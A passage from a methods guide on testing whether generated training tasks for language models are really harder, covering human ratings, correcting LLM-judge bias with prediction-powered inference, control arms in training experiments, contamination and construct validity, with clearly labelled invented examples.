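3. Shorten the rewrite or pad the seed until the two are about the same length, and confirm that neither problem has changed.
4. Hide which task is the rewrite, and put the two in random order.
5. Ask a concrete question about difficulty, such as "Which problem would fewer maths undergraduates solve in 20 minutes?"
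6. Ask separately whether each task is clear and whether its answer key is correct. Show the key only after the rater has answered the difficulty question.
7. Have at least three people rate each pair without consulting each other, and publish their individual verdicts.
8. Have other people attempt some of the tasks, and record their success and time.

Greater expertise doesn't always make someone a better rater. *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty* (2026) studied nonograms, puzzles in which number clues determine a picture. More expert participants gave difficulty ratings that followed a puzzle-solving program's measure of difficulty less closely, possibly because experts find most of the puzzles easy. Likewise, a mathematics professor may see little difference between two school problems even if one is much harder for a student.

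The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If the true rate at which raters prefer the rewrite is 65%, about 85 pairs give an 80% chance of ruling out an even split. A true rate of 60% requires about 195 pairs, and 55% requires about 780. Adding raters per pair makes each verdict more reliable, but it doesn't replace sampling more pairs.

### Comparing the invented rewrites with their seeds

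The team and numbers in this example are invented. The team draws 150 of its 300 valid pairs and shortens each rewrite to the length of its seed. Three mathematicians judge each pair, and a majority calls the rewrite harder in 99 pairs, or 66%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 73%.

The whole interval is above 50%, so the experts find the rewrite harder more often than not, and length can't be the reason. But the share doesn't show how much harder the rewrites are, because a rewrite that adds one tedious step counts as much as one that needs a new idea.

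Random mistakes by the experts pull the share towards 50%. If the majority verdict is right for 80% of pairs, whichever task is harder, then about 77% of the rewrites are really harder, because 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23 is about 0.66. A bias that the experts have in common could instead raise the share. If all three mathematicians assume that a problem with more conditions must be harder, they will overrate the difficulty of many rewrites, and adding more raters with the same habit won't help.

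### Tasks that are too hard for the raters

As a curriculum progresses, its tasks may become too hard for the people rating them. A rater who can't solve either task in a pair mostly judges by appearances, and human ratings are supposed to expose that same weakness in the judge. A checked solution helps raters see what a task requires, but it can also make the task look easier than it is to solve.

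Raters should therefore be able to answer "can't tell", and the team should report how often they do. Discarding those pairs would bias the result, because they probably include many of the hardest rewrites. Suppose the team had drawn 180 pairs, and raters had called the rewrite harder in 99, the seed harder in 51, and answered "can't tell" for 30. The share of rewrites called harder would lie between 99/180, or 55%, and 129/180, or 72%, depending on how specialists would judge those 30.

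If someone is still working on a task when a 30-minute limit expires, the team knows only that the task takes that person longer than that. Leaving out unfinished attempts makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. The team can still use the median time if more than half of the people finish. Otherwise, it can report only the share who solved the task within the limit. When hardly anyone solves the tasks, a panel of strong solvers with a verified answer key provides better evidence than the opinions of people who are guessing.

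### Correcting the judge's average

The invented team's judge compares the same 150 pairs and calls the rewrite harder in 123 (82%), 16 percentage points more than the experts. It agrees with them on 114 pairs (76%). Kappa is 0.52 if the team randomizes the task order and records each verdict as "first task" or "second task". It falls to 0.40 if the team records "rewrite" or "seed", because both the judge and the experts usually choose the rewrite, which raises chance agreement to 60%. The team should report raw agreement alongside kappa.

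More comparisons by the judge won't reveal how much of its preference is bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons between fixed items can't separate quality from the judge's preference for a feature such as length. Raising the estimated quality of every long item and lowering the estimated length bias by the same amount leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. Trusted human labels can help, and so can versions of the same item at different lengths, like those in the padding test.

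Human labels can correct the judge's average without a theory of its biases. The method, called prediction-powered inference, needs human verdicts on a random sample of the items and the judge's verdicts on all of them. In its simplest form,

corrected average = judge's average on the unrated items + average of (human − judge) on the rated items

Suppose that the team had 3,000 valid pairs instead of 300, and that the experts had rated a random 150 of them with the same result as before. The judge calls the rewrite harder in 80% of the other 2,850. The corrected share is

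80% + (66% − 82%) = 64%

The variance of this estimate is the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by the number of unrated pairs, plus the variance of (human − judge) divided by the number of rated pairs. Here the standard error is 3.9 points, the same as for the experts' 66% alone. The judge's 2,850 extra verdicts did not make the estimate more precise because the differences between its verdicts and the experts' vary too much.

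A refined version, called PPI++, gives the judge less weight:

corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unrated items − judge's average on the rated items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the simple form. The best value depends mainly on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Here the best λ is about 0.5, so the estimate is 66% + 0.5 × (80% − 82%) = 65%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Expert ratings alone would need about 33 more pairs to be as precise. With the team's real total of 300 pairs, the simple form would have a standard error of 5.0 points, which is larger than the standard error from the expert ratings alone.

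Dorner and colleagues show that this limit applies to any unbiased correction that uses only these verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the human ones, even unlimited judge verdicts help no more than multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 2 for about 0.7 and 5.3 for 0.9. They also prove that the factor is at most 2 when the judge is no more accurate at marking a model's answers than the model is at answering.

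Correcting the judge is still better than trusting it uncorrected. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the correction on human votes comparing chatbot answers. Two judges each assessed three pairs of chatbots, and the researchers used the human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons, or about 40 to 50 votes per pair. They repeated this 1,000 times. In three of the six cases, the uncorrected judge's 90% interval never contained the true win rate. With PPI++, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as they should, but they were 27 to 30 points wide. An older correction, which estimates the judge's two error rates separately, gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide.

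The simple formula works only if the sample is random. If the team sends the experts only the pairs on which the judge seemed unsure, the average gap between human and judge ratings on those pairs won't apply to the rest. The gap may also change when the generator starts writing a different kind of task, so each new round needs its own human-rated sample. The corrected figure estimates how the experts would have rated every pair, so it includes any mistakes they tend to make.

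## Testing whether the tasks train a better model

Solve rates, judge scores and human ratings all describe the tasks. If "better" means more useful for training, the most direct test is to train a model on the tasks and see how much it improves on problems it hasn't seen.

A training gain is only indirect evidence that the tasks are harder, because tasks can also be more useful if they are more varied, have fewer wrong answer keys or resemble the test more closely. Training can even become more efficient without new tasks. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can learn from far fewer worked solutions if it requests them only for existing problems that it gets wrong. The proof assumes nothing about how difficult the problems are. In each round, their method trains a new model on problems that the earlier models' combined answers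 still get wrong. This removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so the number of solutions needed to reach an error rate of ε grows roughly with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. At an error rate of 1%, those factors are about 5 and 100.

Harder tasks can also fail to improve the model, for example because it never solves them. The tasks may therefore be harder even if the training run is disappointing.

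### Choosing the control arms

A control arm is a training run that differs from the tested run only in the feature being studied. The untrained model is a weak control, because almost any training might improve it. The table lists more informative controls.

| Control arm | What comparing it with the validated rewrites tests |
|---|---|
| The seeds alone | Whether the rewrites are worth more than the tasks the team already had |
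| New tasks of unchanged difficulty | Whether extra difficulty adds anything beyond new material |
| Tasks from an untrained generator | Whether training the generator helped (in self-play) |
| Unfiltered rewrites | Whether checking the tasks helped |
| The same validated rewrites in shuffled order | Whether the easy-to-hard order helped |

The most important control for a claim about difficulty is a set of new tasks that are about as hard as the seeds. Rewritten tasks are new to the model being trained, and a different model worded them. Either of these could improve training even if the tasks were no harder. A generator can write the control tasks using a prompt like Evol-Instruct's sixth, which is designed to produce a new task of similar difficulty. The team should then confirm that a reference solver succeeds on them about as often as on the seeds.

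*Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares several orderings of the same mixture of maths, code and conversations, including a shuffled one, so the choice of tasks can't explain differences in the results. But one of the four difficulty measures in the paper's own method is text length, so an advantage over shuffling wouldn't show that ordering by difficulty helped, rather than ordering by length.

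An experiment can also use the same model to generate all the training sets it compares. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GRADUS, a system that writes practice tasks for customer-service agents, such as changing an airline booking under the company's rules. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write tasks in four ways and trained the same eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an equal amount of data from each. Before this training, the model succeeded on an average of 39% of test tasks. Training raised this to 45%, 51% and 59% with the three simpler methods and to 76% with GRADUS. The method clearly mattered, but GRADUS makes tasks harder, covers more of the rules and repairs faulty tasks, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these three changes.

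Ping and colleagues also tested checking and repair separately, with a larger student and a different generator. Success on telecom support tasks was 65% without these steps and 75% with them. Even here, harder tasks may explain part of the gain. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of the tasks that GRADUS accepted in the first round, but 75% and 83% of those it recovered in the second and third. Repairing tasks can therefore make a set both sounder and harder, whereas discarding faulty ones may make it easier. A team should report a reference solver's results on both its filtered and unfiltered sets.

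### Why everything can't be equal

All arms should start from the same base model and use the same training settings and tests. Ideally they would also match in number of tasks, number of tokens, amount of compute and source of answers, but these goals conflict.

Suppose an attempt at a seed averages 500 tokens and an attempt at a rewrite averages 900. One pass through 320 rewrites then uses as many tokens as one pass through 576 seeds. With equal numbers of tasks, the rewrite arm gets 80% more training text, while with equal numbers of tokens, the seed arm trains on more tasks or repeats each one more often.

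Compute is even harder to equalise, because writing and checking the tasks also uses it. GRADUS probably uses more compute per finished task than the methods it beat, since it makes several attempts at each solution and sends failures back for repair.

The source of answers matters most when a model learns from worked solutions. If people answered the seed tasks and a strong model answered the rewritten ones, the two arms differ in their teachers as well as their tasks. Having one model answer both sets removes that difference, but the model will probably make more mistakes on the harder set, so the answers may still differ in accuracy.

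The team has to choose what to hold equal across the arms based on its claim, and report how the arms differ in everything else. Equal task counts suit a claim that a rewritten task improves the model more than a seed task does. Equal total compute, including the compute used to generate tasks, suits a claim that the curriculum reaches a given score with less compute.

### Three training sets from the same seeds

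Lu and colleagues ran a matched comparison to test MagicBeanStalk, their method of generating new maths problems from existing ones. A strong model solves an existing problem, called the seed, breaks it into two or three easier subproblems and breaks those down again. It then writes harder versions of the smallest subproblems and combines them into a new problem with the same logical structure as the seed.

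For the comparison, they took 2,195 seeds and trained gpt-oss-120b for one pass on each of three training sets of about that size. The scores are averages over four maths competition exams.

| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| The seeds | 65.3 |
| Variants from directly prompting a strong model | 63.9 |
| MagicBeanStalk's problems | 69.2 |

Both generated sets had passed the same filter. The model being trained had to solve each problem between one and seven times in eight attempts, with at least one correct answer inside the token limit. The two sets were therefore in the same broad range of difficulty, yet their results differed by 5.3 points. One set could still have been harder on average within that range, but Lu and colleagues have another explanation. They had GPT-5.6 rate 300 problems from each method from 1 to 5 for novelty and for how well they preserved the seed's reasoning.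 Of MagicBeanStalk's problems, 19.7% scored at least 4 on both, compared with 3.0% of the direct variants. (This is another LLM judge, with the usual uncertainties.)

Direct prompting also used fewer tokens, so Lu and colleagues gave it a slightly larger token budget than MagicBeanStalk on 64 seeds. It then produced a problem that was new, faithful to the seed's reasoning and suitably difficult for 13 of the seeds, up from 3, compared with 28 for MagicBeanStalk. Lu and colleagues didn't train a model on the larger set of direct variants, so the training comparison still gives MagicBeanStalk the advantage of using more tokens.

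The four test papers contain only 120 problems in total. MagicBeanStalk's 3.9-point lead over the seeds amounts to fewer than five problems, and the direct variants' 1.4-point deficit to fewer than two. Lu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and the scores for the seeds and direct variants are the best averages reached during training. MagicBeanStalk was probably the best of the three, but the order of the other two is uncertain.

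The training sets in the main experiment had different sizes. The untrained model averaged 61.2 on eight tests. Training on a full collection of 78,000 existing problems raised this to 62.3, training on only those that passed the filter raised it to 67.0, and MagicBeanStalk raised it to 69.8. So selecting suitable existing problems, without writing any new ones, produced a gain of 5.8 points, compared with 8.6 for MagicBeanStalk.

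Those results also depend heavily on the token limit. Lu and colleagues trained the models with a limit of 16K tokens per response and later tested them with higher limits.

| Average on eight tests | 16K limit | 32K limit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.3 | 75.9 |
| Trained on filtered existing problems | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Trained on direct variants | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained on MagicBeanStalk's problems | 69.6 | 77.4 |

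With a longer output limit, MagicBeanStalk's lead over the untrained model shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5, and training on the filtered existing problems made the model worse. Much of the improvement at 16K may therefore come from learning to finish sooner. But that can't explain all of it, because MagicBeanStalk gained about 11 points at both limits on 47 harder competition problems. Anyone who trains with a short limit should also test with a longer one.

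### What a trained generator adds

Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with a version whose question-writing model received no training. The table shows average scores on seven maths tests. The OctoThinker models derive from Meta's Llama.

| Solver's training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.57 | 48.64 | 26.64 | 36.41 |
| Untrained generator's questions | 45.01 | 52.10 | 27.51 | 36.98 |
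| Trained generator's questions | 49.93 | 53.72 | 29.32 | 38.52 |

On Qwen3-8B, the untrained generator's questions gave 3.46 points of the 5.08-point gain, or about two thirds. Without this control arm, the whole gain would seem to come from training the generator. On Qwen3-4B, the untrained generator's questions gave only a third of the gain, and training the generator added another 4.92 points.

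Those 4.92 points may not come from difficulty. When Huang and colleagues removed the trained generator's penalty for similar questions, the average on Qwen3-4B fell from 49.07 to 45.76, close to the untrained generator's 45.01. Variety may account for much of the trained generator's advantage. They separately removed the filter that keeps questions with middling agreement. The maths average fell to 47.35, and the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 26.69, close to the untrained model's 26.34. The filter affects both difficulty and quality, so this result doesn't show which mattered.

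R-Zero reports slightly inconsistent figures. The final average for Qwen3-4B is 49.93 in the main results, 49.07 in the tests of components and 49.12 in the results by round. The abstract gives a gain of 6.49 points, but the main results imply 7.36. For Qwen3-8B, the text describes a rise from 49.18 to 54.69, but the table gives 48.64 and 53.72. Discrepancies of up to one point don't threaten the large gain on the smaller model, but they matter for the 1.62 points that training the generator added on the larger one, especially as Huang and colleagues give no spread over repeated training runs.

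They also trained Qwen3-4B on an existing set of maths problems with human-provided labels. It averaged 50.6 on the same seven tests, slightly above R-Zero's 49.9. R-Zero's score is impressive for a system that starts with no problems, but it gives no reason to think that the generated questions were better than human ones.

### What else changed between Evol-Instruct's rounds

The best-known training evidence that harder tasks produce better models comes from Evol-Instruct and is now mostly of historical interest. Xu and colleagues trained models on about 52,000 instructions from each round of Evol-Instruct, starting with the original instructions. The average score on nine tests rose from round to round, and they attributed this to the instructions growing more complex.

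The instructions also got longer, the broadening prompt brought in rarer subjects, and ChatGPT wrote new answers to the new instructions. The models learned by imitating those answers, so they may have improved because the answers became more detailed. Training another model on equally new instructions of unchanged difficulty, answered by the same ChatGPT model, would have helped separate these explanations.

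Xu and colleagues' main comparison is better controlled because its two training sets had the same number of instructions and the same source of answers, though not necessarily the same amount of text. They enlarged the original collection to 70,000 instructions using the method that first produced it, and had ChatGPT answer them. They then trained one 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this collection and another on 70,000 instructions sampled from the originals and all four rounds of rewriting. The first model averaged 43.4 and the second 59.0.

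GPT-4 scored three of the nine tests, which can reintroduce length bias. A model trained on longer, more detailed answers will probably write longer answers itself, and GPT-4 may reward them for their length. The average gain was 23.4 points on the three judged tests and 11.6 on the other six, so the judged tests supplied half of the total gain. But GPT-4's preferences can't explain why the score on GSM8K, whose problems have fixed answers, rose from 8 to 37. The rewritten collection did train a better model, although the experiment doesn't establish that difficulty was the reason or that the method would help a much stronger model today.

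### Raising the difficulty in steps

A more direct way to study difficulty is to keep the pool of problems fixed and vary which ones the model trains on. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li et al., October 2026) did this with GSM8K and a small Qwen2.5 model, using reinforcement learning. One arm always trained on problems that the current model solved three to five times in eight attempts. Another started with easier problems and moved to harder ones whenever progress stalled. Each arm had three runs. The untrained model scored 61.4%.

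| Training | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole training set, no selection by difficulty | 64.4% |
| Whole training set, easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Always problems solved 3–5 times in 8 | 64.5% |
| Stepped up to problems solved 2–4 times in 8 | 65.9% |
| Stepped up again, to problems solved 1–3 times in 8 | 64.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that moving to moderately harder problems helps and that going further hurts. The evidence that moderately harder problems help is tentative, because there were only three runs. The stepped arm peaked 1.4 points above the arm that stayed at medium difficulty (95% interval about −0.1 to 2.9) and only 0.7 points above the simple easy-to-hard order (−1.0 to 2.3). The evidence that going further hurts is clearer, with a fall of 1.9 points after the last step (about 0.7 to 3.0).

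The cause of that fall is less clear, because the model had also trained for another 100 updates. Li and colleagues monitored each stage with 128 held-out problems. In two of the three runs, 100 extra updates at the previous difficulty lowered accuracy on that stage's monitoring problems by 9 and 12 points. (They went back to the earlier, better version before moving on.) So the model could get worse without any increase in difficulty. To attribute the fall to the harder problems, they would also need to train a model for 100 more updates at the previous difficulty and give it the same final test.

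The study also has no arm that starts with problems solved in two to four of eight attempts, so it can't separate the benefit of those problems from the benefit of working up to them. The stepped arm had a smaller pool because of the monitoring problems. Li and colleagues say that the results compare complete procedures and don't isolate a single factor.

The comparison between the first two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of problem order. Easy-to-hard training used the same problems as ordinary training and scored about 0.8 points higher in each of the three runs.

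### Reading learning curves

A learning curve plots performance on held-out problems against training steps, examples or compute. It can show that one set of tasks teaches faster and another teaches more, which a single final score can't. The invented team gets the following curves when it trains a small maths model on its seeds and on its validated rewrites. (The scores are invented.)

| Invented test score after | 0 steps | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
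|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 46.0 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Validated rewrites | 46.0 | 47.9 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 50.9 |

The seeds are ahead after 100 steps, but the rewrites overtake them before step 200 and lead by 2.6 points at step 300 and by only 0.8 at step 400. The team could truthfully report any of these results, so it has to decide beforehand when to stop, or choose the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) using a separate set of problems not used in the final test.

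Choosing each arm's best checkpoint by its test score inflates the result. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The inflation is larger for an arm with more checkpoints.

In Li and colleagues' study, the rule for choosing checkpoints can change the result as much as the curriculum does. In one run at constant medium difficulty, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.0% in 50 updates and later reached 64.7%. The researchers used the best test score from each such run, which averages 64.5%, whereas the last scores average only 63.0%. They chose the stepped arm's checkpoints using the monitoring problems, so using the best scores for the baselines favoured the baselines. The stepped arm led by 1.4 points. Its lead would have been 1.0 point if both arms had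 used their last checkpoints, and 2.9 points if only the medium arm had.

Some models' scores also fall late in training. In R-Zero, Qwen3-4B started at 42.57 and scored 48.06, 48.44, 49.12 and 46.52 after the first four rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first round. The next two rounds added about a point, and the fourth lost more than they had added. The headline results stop at round three, when this model peaked. A smaller 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

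The declining accuracy of R-Zero's answer keys may help explain why models eventually get worse, though Huang and colleagues found no particular level of accuracy at which the decline began. The smallest model started to decline when about 71% of its keys were right, while Qwen3-4B was still improving at 49%. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce diversity or amplify a model's biases. Whatever the cause, a team that claims its curriculum can keep improving a model should continue training past the best round and publish the results from every round.

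### Contaminated tests and random rewards

A test is contaminated if its problems, or close copies of them, were in the training data. An automated curriculum can cause this indirectly if the generator was itself trained on the test problems and reproduces them as "new" tasks. Those tasks will look unusually useful. The team should search the generated tasks for copies and paraphrases of test problems, and use some tests released after the generator was trained.

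Even when they don't copy test tasks, generated tasks can be closer to the test than the control tasks are. GRADUS's practice tasks come from the same simulated airline and shop systems as its test tasks, although Ping and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the curriculum. Sharing systems is appropriate for training an agent to work in them, but the scores are weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere.

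A model can also improve when its rewards don't depend on whether its answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when only correct answers earned a reward. Similar rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues found that training made the Qwen model write its reasoning as code more often, which it already did before training. The random rewards seem to have brought out an existing ability without teaching a new one.

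Later work suggests that contamination was part of the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and the model reproduced the rest exactly for more than half. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which the model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

A gain over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that the tasks were good, particularly with a Qwen2.5 model and an old maths test. To check a gain, a team can add an arm with the same tasks and random rewards, and repeat the experiment with a base model from another family. R-Zero's gains were 7.4 and 5.1 points on the two Qwen3 models but only 2.7 and 2.1 on the two OctoThinker models. This shows how much a curriculum's apparent value can depend on the model that trains on it, but it doesn't prove that the Qwen gains were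 spurious, since the models differ in many ways.

### Training on the invented tasks

The invented team now trains its small maths model on four sets of tasks. About 320 of the 400 rewrites survive its audit, so each arm gets 320 tasks. The team fixes the number of steps at 300 in advance, uses a new test with checkable answers and runs each arm three times with different random numbers. It doesn't need an untrained-generator arm, because its generator never received any training, or a shuffled arm, because it makes no claim about order. (All the numbers are invented.)

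| Invented training set | Mean test score over three runs |
|---|---|
| Seeds | 50.0 |
| New tasks of unchanged difficulty | 51.9 |
| Unfiltered rewrites | 51.2 |
| Validated rewrites | 52.6 |

Scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 0.9 points from run to run. The standard error of the difference between two arms is

√(0.9²/3 + 0.9²/3) ≈ 0.73

With only three runs per arm, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The t distribution gives 2.78, so each difference is uncertain by about 2.0 points either way.

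| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Validated rewrites minus seeds | 2.6 | 0.6 to 4.6 |
| New tasks of unchanged difficulty minus seeds | 1.9 | −0.1 to 3.9 |
| Validated minus unfiltered rewrites | 1.4 | −0.6 to 3.4 |
| Validated rewrites minus new tasks of unchanged difficulty | 0.7 | −1.3 to 2.7 |

The validated rewrites train a better model than the seeds, so the team can say the rewrites are more useful for this model and this test. It can't credit the gain to difficulty, because new tasks no harder than the seeds produced 1.9 of the 2.6 points, and the remaining 0.7 could easily be chance. The team can't rule out an effect of difficulty either, because the last interval extends to 2.7 points, which is as large as the whole gain.

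Repeated runs need to repeat the training as well as the test. Ping and colleagues averaged each score over five runs of the test, which reduces the noise in measuring one trained model but doesn't show how much the score would change with another training run. The invented intervals cover variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test problems.

Four arms also allow six pairwise comparisons. If all the arms were equally good, at least one of the six 95% intervals for the differences would have about a 20% chance of excluding zero, so the team should name the comparisons that matter before training.

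To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 points, the team would need about 26 runs per arm. It might need fewer runs if it split its validated rewrites into those much harder than their seeds and those barely harder, then trained on each half separately. Both halves would be equally new and come from the same generator, so a clear difference in results would be better evidence about difficulty, provided the tasks in each half also had similar lengths and subjects.

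## Combining results that disagree

The invented team's tests don't all point the same way, so it has to decide how much each result should count.

Epidemiologists often can't run the experiment they want, so they compare several imperfect studies. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining results from approaches whose main sources of bias are largely unrelated. If such approaches agree, bias is an unlikely explanation, because each would have to be wrong for a different reason and still reach the same answer.

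Lawlor and colleagues also want researchers to state the direction of each bias and, ideally, to include approaches with opposite biases. Length bias and wrong answer keys have different causes, but both make rewrites look harder. Expert raters are useful here because they tend to compress the difficulty scale, which should shrink the gap between rewrites and seeds. If they still rate the rewrites as harder, compression can't explain the difference.

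Analysing the same data in several ways isn't triangulation. If a team applies a paired test and an IRT model to one set of solver attempts, wrong answer keys will distort both.

### How two judges can agree and both be wrong

Suppose two judges score tasks whose difficulty and length are unrelated. Put difficulty and length on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and let each judge's score be

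score = 0.3 × difficulty + 0.9 × length + random error

The errors are independent across judges and have a variance of 0.1, so each score has a variance of 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.10 = 1. The correlation between judges is high, at 0.3² + 0.9² = 0.90, but each judge's correlation with difficulty is only 0.3. Averaging reduces the random errors but not the length bias, so even the average of a hundred judges would have a correlation of only 0.32 with difficulty.

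If the two weights are swapped, both judges become good measures of difficulty, and their correlation is still 0.90. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves for a similar model that more scores can't show which case is true. The padding test can distinguish them, because an extra standard deviation of length would raise the scores by 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

Shin and Sala used edits like this to find which irrelevant features affect the scores of a panel of judges, then weighted the judges to reduce those effects. Their method beat the alternatives on 11 of 12 datasets. On the remaining dataset, the best method was *CARE* (2026), which is meant to infer shared influences such as verbosity from the scores alone. None of the datasets concerned task difficulty, and Shin and Sala's method depends on edits that leave quality unchanged.

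Judges from different companies still make correlated errors, so combining them helps less than one might expect. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

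People can share a judge's bias too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench using only surface features of the answers. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing the content. This doesn't prove that people voted on those features, since better answers may also have different surface features.

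### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

Any test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method of measurement. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by each of several methods and correlating all the results. In one of their examples, a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on whether classmates liked a child than on how courteous the child was.

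For a curriculum, the traits could be difficulty, clarity and length:

- The judge rates each task on all three, in separate calls.
- People attempt each task, then rate its clarity and length. Difficulty is the share of people who fail.
- Solvers attempt each task many times. Difficulty is their failure rate, clarity is the share of attempts that follow the most common reading of the task, and length is the number of tokens in the task.

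Length doesn't need three methods, since a program can count words. We include it in the matrix to detect measures of difficulty that correlate with length. The correlations below are invented. D, C and L stand for difficulty, clarity and length, and bold marks correlations between two methods measuring the same trait. The values in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between repeated measurements of a trait by one method.

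| | Judge D | Judge C | Judge L | People D | People C | People L | Solvers D | Solvers C | Solvers L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge D | (.93) | | | | | | | | |
| Judge C | .09 | (.85) | | | | | | | |
| Judge L | .57 | .03 | (.95) | | | | | | |
| People D | **.40** | −.02 | .18 | (.75) | | | | | |
| People C | −.03 | **.42** | .02 | .09 | (.70) | | | | |
| People L | .48 | .01 | **.72** | .19 | .03 | (.80) | | | |
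| Solvers D | **.38** | −.12 | .09 | **.58** | −.14 | .08 | (.85) | | |
| Solvers C | −.02 | **.30** | .01 | −.03 | **.35** | .02 | −.10 | (.60) | |
| Solvers L | .57 | .02 | **.86** | .19 | .01 | **.76** | .10 | .01 | (1.00) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things:

- The bold values should be clearly above zero.
- Each bold value should be higher than the values in its row and column that share neither a trait nor a method.
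- It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should be related in a similar way whatever the method.

The judge's difficulty score passes only the first test. It is the most reliable of the three measures of difficulty but the least valid. It correlates more strongly with the number of tokens (0.57) than with people (0.40) or solvers (0.38). The judge's ratings of difficulty and length also have a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.19 for people and 0.10 for solvers. People and solvers agree with each other about difficulty (0.58) more than either agrees with the judge.

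The team should calculate these correlations within one round. If it mixes seeds with rewrites, any two measures that both rise between rounds will correlate.

### Statistical models of validity

Random error lowers correlations, so a noisy measure can look less valid than it is. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities roughly corrects for this. In the invented matrix, the correction raises the correlation between people and solvers from 0.58 to 0.73, but the one between the judge and solvers only from 0.38 to 0.43. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) correct for error by measuring each trait in several ways within each method, and they formally test Campbell and Fiske's criteria. They warn that more elaborate models, with separate factors for traits and methods, often fail to give usable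 estimates.

Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to AI benchmarks. Desai and colleagues compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. Using an LLM judge in both benchmarks strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.53), while measuring the same concept made no clear difference (−0.06). When they also distinguished multiple-choice from exact-match scoring, the concept did matter, but only half as much as the format. Existing benchmarks don't pair every concept with every format, so the two effects are hard to separate. A curriculum team can avoid this problem by measuring every trait with every method.

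Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from a factor model, which treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities plus error. The main "capability" that factor models find is often just the size of the language model. Kearns therefore includes size as a known influence on capabilities, and the resulting model predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws. Length could cause the same problem in a curriculum. If most of the measures rise with length, the team may mistake a length factor for difficulty, so word count should go into the model as a known variable.

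### What conflicting results usually mean

When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the supposed trait is more than one trait. The third is easy to overlook, but difficulty for people and difficulty for a model with a code tool may be different properties.

The next test should not share the suspected weakness of the first. *Triangulation in biomedical research* (2025) quotes this rule with approval. For example, padding the text and seeing whether its score rises is a good way to check a judge for length bias. Adding a second judge is a poor check because it may have the same bias.

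| Result | Most likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score rises, solve rate stays flat | The judge rewards length or style, or the solver already solves nearly everything | Pad the seeds; count the pairs that the solver always or never solves |
| Solve rate falls, and so does the share of valid tasks | Broken tasks explain some or all of the fall | Compare solve rates on audited pairs only |
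| People find the rewrites harder, solvers don't | The rewrites add tedious work that a tool does easily, or people are judging by appearances | Turn off the solvers' tools; have people attempt the tasks |
| Solvers find the rewrites harder, people don't | The solvers share a blind spot, or run out of tokens | Add an unrelated solver; raise the token limit |
| Tasks are harder, training gains are flat | The tasks are too hard for this model, or there were too few runs | Count the tasks that the model solves only sometimes, then train on those |
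| Training improves, tasks are no harder | The tasks are newer, more varied or closer to the test | Train on new tasks of unchanged difficulty; search for copies of test problems |

### Why one combined score hides the problem

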